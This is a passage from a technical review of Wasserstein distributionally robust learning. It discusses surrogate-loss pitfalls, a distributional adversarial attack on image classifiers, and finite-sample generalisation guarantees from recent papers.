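The gain for the 2020 network is doubtful, because seven of the eight configurations Bai and colleagues tried on it lowered its distributional accuracy. Retraining only the last layer reduced both kinds of robustness in every setting for the TRADES network, but gave the best results for the two networks trained on synthetic images. Bai and colleagues did not compare their results with networks fine-tuned for equally long with ordinary TRADES, so some of the gains may come from the additional training itself. They also tested the networks with the same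 type of attack they used in training, and a stronger one now exists.

### Why a surrogate loss can misjudge robust error

Classifiers are trained on a surrogate loss such as cross-entropy because the 0-1 loss has no useful gradient. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) prove that worst-case surrogate loss and worst-case error rate rank models the same way for all samples, radii and pairs of models only if the surrogate is a positive multiple of the 0-1 loss plus a constant for each label. Cross-entropy and hinge loss do not satisfy this condition, nor does any other loss that rewards confidence.

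The model with the lower worst-case cross-entropy can have a much higher worst-case error rate. Suppose there are two classes, all the data are at one point, and $p=2$. The first model is correct with a cross-entropy of 0.01 everywhere except at a single point at distance $1.05r$, where its two scores are tied. A tie counts as an error and has a cross-entropy of 0.69. The adversary can move 90% of the data to that point, which gives a worst-case cross-entropy of about 0.62 and a worst-case error rate of 90%. The second model is barely correct everywhere, with a constant cross-entropy of 0.68. It makes no errors under any attack, but robust training on cross-entropy selects the first model because its worst-case cross-entropy is lower.

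Le and colleagues prove that such pairs exist at every positive radius, for pointwise and distributional attacks, with one error rate arbitrarily close to 100% and the other exactly 0. But their proof allows models that change abruptly at a single point, which trained networks do not do, so it does not show how often robust training goes wrong in practice. When they compared one CIFAR-10 network with eight others on the full test set, one of the eight had both higher accuracy and higher cross-entropy under attack. This disagreement is milder than the theorem allows, and it was measured with attacks that only approximate the worst case.

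### Searching for errors, then allocating the budget

For the 0-1 loss, which measures robust error directly, the adversary's best strategy is to move the inputs closest to the error region first. Gradient steps do not follow this rule. Suppose three images are at distances 0.5, 1 and 3 from the nearest error, and the mean squared movement can be at most 0.5. If the loss is equally steep at all three, the first-order expansion moves each by 0.71. Only the first image becomes an error, and it moves farther than necessary. The best attack moves the first image by 0.5 and the second by 1, which uses 1.25 of the 1.5 total squared movement allowed. The remaining 0.25 can move about 3% of the third image's weight to an error, so the error rate is 68% instead of 33%.

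Le and colleagues' attack has two stages that follow this logic:

1. For each correctly classified image, find a nearby error. The search picks the wrong classes with the highest scores and, for each one, takes up to 16 gradient steps that raise its score relative to the correct class. When the prediction changes, repeated halving of the last step finds an error closer to the boundary. The search keeps the closest error it has found.
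2. Decide how much of each image's weight to move there. A linear program maximises the error rate within the shared budget.

Each step is a quarter of the radius $r$, so the search can travel up to $4r$ from an image. A distributional attack can move some images farther than $r$ to cause errors, and a search limited to $r$ would miss those errors. The second stage can also use candidates from any other attack.

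The experiments cover 18 RobustBench networks in the ∞-norm with $p=2$, at a radius of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The table gives the average accuracy in percent under three attacks, and lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 (10 networks) | CIFAR-100 (4 networks) | ImageNet (4 networks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 gradient attack | 45.6 | 23.2 | 35.1 |
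| Candidates from the 2023 attack, optimised weights | 33.6 | 14.2 | 25.1 |
| Candidates from the new search, optimised weights | 29.5 | 9.1 | 17.7 |

The new attack gave the lowest accuracy on every network. On one undefended network, it tied with the other optimised-weight attacks at 0%. The 2023 figures therefore considerably overstated distributional robustness. The improvement in the second row is not due to the weights alone, because Le and colleagues also ran the old attack at four times the radius and used bisection to move its errors closer to the boundary.

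One CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 93.68% on clean data, 73.82% under the strongest pointwise attack tested on it, and 42.57% under the new distributional attack. The new search has an advantage only for distributional attacks. In pointwise attacks on a small CIFAR-10 network, it reduced accuracy to 58.54%, while AutoAttack reduced it to 55.54%.

Like any attack, the new one gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A guarantee would require a certified distance for each image within which no perturbation causes an error. Applying the closest-first rule to these distances would give an upper bound on the worst-case error rate.

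For smooth networks, the first-order expansion is exact only as the radius tends to zero, and at any fixed radius it is a heuristic estimate. The same holds for ReLU networks when no data point lies on a kink. The second-order formula is exact in the same limit, but its conditions exclude training samples and most neural networks. The robust accuracy estimate and the fine-tuning method are heuristics. For any classifier, an attack that stays within the budget gives a lower bound on the worst-case error rate. The distributional worst case is always at least as large as the pointwise one.

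## How much data the guarantees need

Attacks and certificates describe how a model behaves around a particular sample. New data come from a true distribution $P$ that nobody observes. Write $V_N(\theta,\varepsilon)$ for the worst-case loss around a sample of $N$ points and $V_P(\theta,\varepsilon)$ for the worst-case loss around $P$. The most useful guarantee would be that, with high probability over the draw of the sample,

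$$\mathbb E_P[\ell(\theta,Z)]\ \le\ V_N(\theta,\varepsilon)\qquad\text{for every allowed }\theta.$$

The guarantee has to hold for all models at once because training picks the model after seeing the sample. When it does, the value that robust training minimises is an upper bound on the chosen model's true expected loss, with no correction term. Ordinary training loss doesn't provide such a bound because it tends to be lower than the true expected loss.

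### A ball that contains the true distribution

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn obtained the guarantee by making the Wasserstein ball large enough to contain $P$ with high probability. The inequality then holds for any loss, but in dimension $d>2$ the radius must be of order $N^{-1/d}$. With a million points and $d=100$, $N^{-1/d}$ is about 0.87, while $N^{-1/2}$ is 0.001, and halving the radius would take $2^{100}$ times as much data.

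The radius shrinks so slowly because sample points are sparse in high dimensions. For a million points from a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, at least 86% of the Gaussian's probability typically lies more than 6 units from every sample point. The Wasserstein-1 distance between the sample and the Gaussian is therefore above 5. Kuhn and colleagues note in their 2019 tutorial that the rate is essentially optimal, so a sharper estimate of the distance would not make the radius shrink much faster.

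The tutorial also notes that containing $P$ is sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary. For linear losses $\theta^\top z$ in the Gaussian example, the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein-1 ball of radius $r$ is the sample average loss plus $r\|\theta\|_2$, so the guarantee only requires $r$ to exceed the distance between the sample mean and the true mean. That distance is about 0.01, so a ball with a radius hundreds of times too small to contain $P$ can still give a valid bound for every linear loss.

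Robust training also isn't guaranteed to have an advantage just because the ball contains $P$. If $P$ lies in a Wasserstein-1 ball of radius $r$ and every loss has Lipschitz constant at most $L$, the robust model's true loss is at most $2Lr$ above the lowest achievable loss. *Generalization Bounds on Optimal Control for Transformer Training and Wasserstein Distributional Robustness* (2026) derives a bound of this form and concludes that robust and ordinary minimisers have the same worst-case generalisation performance.

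### From one loss to a whole class of models

Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, gave the first finite-sample guarantee for general losses with a radius of order $1/\sqrt N$. Earlier results with this rate held only for special models or as $N$ goes to infinity with the dimension fixed. Gao assumes that $P$ satisfies a transportation-information inequality,

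$$W_p(Q,P)\le\sqrt{\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)}\qquad\text{for every }Q,$$

where $W_p$ is the Wasserstein-$p$ distance, $p$ is between 1 and 2, and $\tau$ is a constant. For $p=1$, every distribution on a bounded set satisfies it, as does every distribution with tails as light as a Gaussian's.

For a fixed loss, the sample average falls well below the true expected loss only if the sample looks as if it came from a distribution $Q$ with a lower expected loss. The probability of this is roughly $e^{-N\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}$. If every such $Q$ is at least a distance $\rho$ from $P$, the inequality makes this probability at most about $e^{-N\rho^2/\tau}$. So, with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$, the sample average underestimates the expected loss by no more than an adversary could lower the expected loss by moving $P$ a distance of at most $\sqrt{\tau t/N}$. For $p=1$, this amount is at most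 $\sqrt{\tau t/N}$ times the loss's Lipschitz constant.

This adversary lowers the loss around $P$, but the robust learner's adversary raises it around the sample. Gao connects the two adversaries. When $p=1$, he uses the Lipschitz penalty, for losses where that penalty is exact. When $p=2$, he uses the first-order expansion, for smooth losses.

Gao extends the bound to all models by covering the parameter set with small balls and applying the bound to one model in each. The number of balls grows exponentially with the number of parameters $n$, which raises the required radius of the ambiguity set to order $\sqrt{n/N}$, up to logarithmic factors. The true loss may still exceed the worst-case loss by a small term, of order $1/N$ for $p=1$ and $n/N$ for $p=2$. A finer analysis uses local Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the losses with small slopes can fit random signs. For some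 model classes, this analysis removes the dependence on dimension.

### Charging the sampling error to the budget

Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, remove the extra term by analysing the dual objective as a whole. Write $\ell^c_\lambda$ for the c-transform at multiplier $\lambda$, and suppose that the optimal multiplier never falls below some $\lambda_{\text{low}}>0$. Define

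$$\varepsilon_N=\sup_{\theta,\ \lambda\ge\lambda_{\text{low}}}\frac1\lambda\Big(\mathbb E_P[\ell^c_\lambda(Z)]-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell^c_\lambda(\hat z_i)\Big).$$

This is the largest sampling error in the c-transforms, converted into units of budget. For every $\lambda\ge\lambda_{\text{low}}$,

$$\lambda\varepsilon+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell^c_\lambda(\hat z_i)\ \ge\ \lambda(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_N)+\mathbb E_P[\ell^c_\lambda(Z)].$$

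Minimising both sides over $\lambda$ gives $V_N(\theta,\varepsilon)\ge V_P(\theta,\varepsilon-\varepsilon_N)$. If the budget $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\varepsilon_N$, the right side is at least the true expected loss, so the guarantee holds exactly.

Standard concentration results show that $\varepsilon_N$ is of order $1/(\lambda_{\text{low}}\sqrt N)$, so the proof depends on a good lower bound for the multiplier. When the cost is squared distance, the first-order expansion suggests such a bound. The worst-case loss rises by about $G\sqrt\varepsilon$, where $G$ is the root mean square gradient, so its slope in $\varepsilon$, which is the optimal multiplier, is about $G/(2r)$ at radius $r=\sqrt\varepsilon$. With a lower bound of this order, the sampling error uses a budget $\varepsilon_N$ of order $r/\sqrt N$, which is less than the available $r^2$ once $r$ exceeds a constant times $1/\sqrt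 N$.

This requires $G$ under the true distribution to stay above a positive constant for all allowed models. Azizian and colleagues also assume that the data lie in the interior of a compact convex set and that the losses have bounded, Lipschitz first and second derivatives in the data. Networks with smooth activations and bounded weights can satisfy these conditions, but networks with rectified linear units cannot.

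The radius also has an upper limit. If the budget lets the adversary move all the data to points where some model's loss is highest, the multiplier for that model can be zero and the argument fails. The critical budget is the smallest budget that allows this under $P$. In the threshold example it is 1, the transport cost of moving all the data from 0 to 1.

Any budget beyond $\varepsilon_N$ protects against distribution shift. If sampling error requires a radius of $r_N$, a ball of radius $r$ around the sample covers every distribution within $\sqrt{r(r-r_N)}$ of $P$. With $r_N=0.01$ and $r=0.05$, this distance is about 0.045. $V_N$ is also at most the worst-case loss around $P$ with radius $\sqrt{r(r+r_N)}$, so the guarantee is not much more pessimistic than necessary.

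### Nonsmooth losses and general costs

*Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) extends the exact guarantee to losses that need only be continuous in the data. The data space can be any compact metric space, including one with categorical features. The transport cost can be any finite continuous function that is zero only when nothing moves. The set of allowed losses must be compact and have a finite entropy integral, a measure of how many distinct functions the set contains. Hinge loss, k-means and networks with rectified linear units or max-pooling can all qualify.

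Their main step is again a lower bound on the multiplier. For a given multiplier, each model's adversary uses some amount of budget under $P$. Le and Malick prove that the smallest such amount over all models approaches the critical budget as the multiplier falls to zero. Every adversary therefore uses more than a quarter of the critical budget when the multiplier is below some positive threshold. If the budget is less than a quarter of the critical budget, the optimal multiplier must lie above that threshold. The amount used can jump from one model to the next, but compactness ensures that it cannot approach zero along a sequence of models.

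Le and Malick describe their rate as $1/\sqrt N$, like that of Azizian and colleagues, but it applies to the budget rather than the radius. When the transport cost is squared distance, a budget of order $N^{-1/2}$ corresponds to a radius of order $N^{-1/4}$. Ignoring constants, the radius for a million data points is then about 0.032, compared with 0.001 at the rate of Azizian and colleagues.

The larger radius is unavoidable at this level of generality. Suppose half of the true data are at 0 and half at 1. The loss is 0 up to $z=1/4$, rises linearly to 1 at $z=3/4$, and stays at 1. With a million points, the share of the sample at 1 has a standard deviation of 0.0005. The adversary does best by moving data from 0 to $1/2$, which raises the loss by 2 per unit of squared distance. With a radius of 0.001, the adversary can raise the average loss by only 0.000002, so the guarantee fails for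 nearly half of all samples. With a radius of 0.032, it can raise the average loss by 0.002, or four standard deviations. Azizian and colleagues exclude this example because the loss has zero gradient at every data point.

For ReLU networks, the compactness conditions are mostly mild. Pixel values are bounded, and one can truncate unbounded inputs. The weights must also be bounded, and the set of allowed weights must exclude networks with the same cross-entropy for every input and label, such as the network whose weights are all zero. If the class contains such a network, the critical budget is zero and the theorem does not apply. The corresponding results for linear models similarly keep the parameters away from zero. The theorem also excludes 0-1 loss, which is discontinuous, and the common choice of an infinite cost for changing a label.

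Both papers treat entropic versions of the robust problem, but entropy makes the guarantee inexact. Azizian and colleagues show that the computed value bounds the expected loss on true data with added noise, and they no longer need the condition on gradients. Le and Malick bound the true loss minus an entropy term, provided the budget exceeds the average cost of the noise. Their theorem requires an entropy penalty in the adversary's objective, so it does not directly cover the Sinkhorn set, where entropy counts only towards the budget.

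### What the constants mean for large networks

A rate of $1/\sqrt N$ does not depend directly on the data dimension, but its constant depends on the model class. In Le and Malick's theorem, the entropy integral grows like $\sqrt n$ for a model with $n$ parameters. The constant also grows like $1/\lambda_{\text{low}}^2$ when $\lambda_{\text{low}}$ is small, and the proof gives no general formula for $\lambda_{\text{low}}$.

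The theorem requires enormous samples even when the values are favourable. Suppose the largest loss, $\lambda_{\text{low}}$ and the critical budget all equal 1. At 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 700,000 data points even if the entropy integral is zero. If the integral equals $\sqrt n$ and the network has a million parameters, the requirement rises to about 600 billion.

The constants can be poor for small models too. For logistic regression, Le and Malick prove only that

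$$\lambda_{\text{low}}\ge\frac{\omega}{8(1+e^{D\Omega})},$$

where $\omega$ and $\Omega$ are the smallest and largest squared parameter norms and $D$ is the diameter of a ball containing the data. With $\omega=1$ and $D\Omega=10$, this lower bound is about $1/176{,}000$.

Gao's Lipschitz bound has the same problem. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Any two images are at most about 55 apart in Euclidean distance. With Gao's value of $\tau$ for bounded data, the bound needs a radius above 1,000 to cover all such networks. For a single network fixed before seeing the data, a radius of about 0.6 is enough at 95% confidence. Most of the difference comes from covering every network in the class, including those that training would never reach.

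*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) avoids counting parameters. Let $g(t)$ be the largest increase in loss within distance $t$ of any training point. The smallest concave function that is never below $g$, evaluated at the radius, bounds how much a Wasserstein-1 adversary can raise the average loss. The loss need not be Lipschitz or even continuous. Chu also uses this idea to bound the complexity that robust training adds, without the width and depth factors in earlier bounds. However, the generalisation bound again needs a radius of order $N^{-1/d}$. Chu suggests that this bound can still help for some networks with far more parameters than data.

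### Fixed budgets, soft limits and reweighting

A learner who expects a shift of a certain size has no reason to shrink the budget as the sample grows. Birrell and Shen (2026) prove that, with the budget fixed, the robust problem on the sample approaches the robust problem on the true distribution for losses that lie between 0 and $\beta$ and are Lipschitz in the input. Their transport costs can keep labels fixed, and they include pointwise attacks and softer versions that allow free movement within a small ball and penalize movement beyond it.

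The probability that the first optimal value exceeds the second by at least $2D_N+s$ is at most $e^{-2s^2N/\beta^2}$, and the same bound holds with the two values swapped. Here $D_N$ is $12/\sqrt N$ times an entropy integral for the losses and the multiplier. The bound does not depend on the budget, whereas some earlier bounds grow without limit as the budget shrinks and others do not shrink to zero as $N$ grows.

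The multiplier can be arbitrarily large, but the proof only has to cover a bounded range because the c-transform approaches the worst loss within the free ball as the multiplier grows. If the transport cost outside the ball grows like the $q$-th power of the excess distance, the multiplier adds about as much complexity as $q$ extra parameters. For pointwise attacks, it adds none. The bounds therefore require little more data for robust training than for ordinary training, but the bound for ordinary training already requires far too much data for large networks.

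Birrell and Shen prove a similar result for OT-regularised divergences, which let the adversary reweight the data before moving them. Their result covers only classification and requires each class to be common enough in the sample. The adversary's best choice may be to put most of the weight on the class with the highest attainable loss, which it cannot do if the sample contains too few examples of that class. With 50,000 points, the term that accounts for this possible shortage is negligible for a class with a 10% share. For a class with a 1% share, it can be about 8% if the proof requires at least half the expected number of examples.

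### Networks that grow with the data

An upper bound on the true loss is of little use if the model class contains no good model. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression*, therefore compare a trained ReLU network with the best robust regression function of a given smoothness $a\ge1$ (roughly, the number of bounded derivatives). The network grows with the sample, and a limit on its weights controls its Lipschitz constant. For Lipschitz losses, its expected excess worst-case loss is at most of order

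$$N^{-a/(2d+3a)}+r\,N^{(d+1)/(2d+3a)},$$

with an extra factor of $(\log N)^{3/2}$ on the first term. For squared error and $p\ge2$, the first rate improves to $N^{-2a/(2d+5a)}$, again up to logarithmic factors.

The bound again weakens as the dimension grows, because the network has to learn an arbitrary smooth function. With $a=2$ and a million points, $N^{-a/(2d+3a)}$ is 0.063 for $d=2$ and 0.87 for $d=100$, and the logarithmic factor is about 51. If the radius $r$ is fixed, the second term grows with the sample size, because the network grows too and larger networks may have larger Lipschitz constants. At these network sizes, the bound guarantees convergence only if $r$ shrinks fast enough.

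Liu and colleagues show that a small excess worst-case loss also limits the network's excess loss on nearby distributions. On any distribution within $r$ of $P$, the excess loss is at most the excess worst-case loss plus $4r$ times the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the prediction error.

### When the adversary stops early

All these results assume that the exact worst-case loss, $V_N$, is known. For neural networks, gradient ascent usually finds only a lower value, $\hat V$. The guarantee then bounds the true expected loss by $\hat V$ plus the shortfall, $V_N-\hat V$, which is usually unknown.

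Suppose that, in the threshold example, the true distribution puts 10% of its probability at 1 and the rest at 0. A sample of 20 points then has a 12% chance of being all zeros. For such a sample and a budget of 0.25, the exact worst-case loss is again 0.25. This is above the true expected loss of 0.1, so the exact guarantee holds. But gradient ascent again returns 0, which is not an upper bound on the true expected loss.

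An error in the search over $z$, unlike one in the multiplier, can invalidate the upper bound. Liu and colleagues give a correction for when the data space is bounded. If the cost is squared distance and the loss has Lipschitz constant $L$ per unit of distance, the exact penalised adversary can raise the average objective by at most $L^2/(4\lambda)$. An adversary that never does worse than leaving the data in place therefore falls short of the exact one by at most that amount. But adding $L^2/(4\lambda)$ to the certificate $\lambda r^2+\hat F$, where $\hat F$ is the computed penalised objective, gives at least the average loss plus $Lr$ for every $\lambda$, so the corrected certificate is never better than the Lipschitz penalty, which can be computed without an adversary.

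Birrell and Shen allow for imperfect training, but they measure the training error with the exact worst-case loss. With an inexact adversary, their theorem applies only if one can bound how far the computed loss falls below the exact worst-case loss for the trained model. This is hard because training favours models with a low computed loss, including models whose loss is low only because the adversary's search failed to find the worst case.

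Held-out data give a narrower guarantee, for one fixed attack. If the attack changes each of 10,000 held-out images separately, then with 95% probability the true error rate under that attack is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one, however large the network is. A stronger attack may cause more errors.

### Choosing the radius

The theorems give rates, but their constants are too large or too uncertain to set a radius. Gao notes that people often use cross-validation instead. The exact guarantee still holds if the chosen radius is above the required minimum, because the worst-case loss never falls as the radius grows. Cross-validation on data from the same source cannot determine how large a future shift will be, so protecting against shift requires a separate judgement about its size. Azizian et al. and Le and Malick both leave an efficient method for choosing the radius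 to future work.

On compact data spaces, the exact worst-case loss bounds the true expected loss from above with high probability for linear models, kernel regression and smooth networks that meet the conditions on gradients and budgets. The same holds for hinge loss, k-means and ReLU networks with bounded weights if the critical budget is positive, the cost is finite and the sample and budget are large enough. Gao's guarantees are bounds with a small extra error, and those of Birrell and Shen are approximations with a proven error for bounded Lipschitz losses. The available constants make these guarantees uninformative for networks of the usual size. Values computed by gradient attacks are heuristic estimates, and the guarantees do not apply to them.
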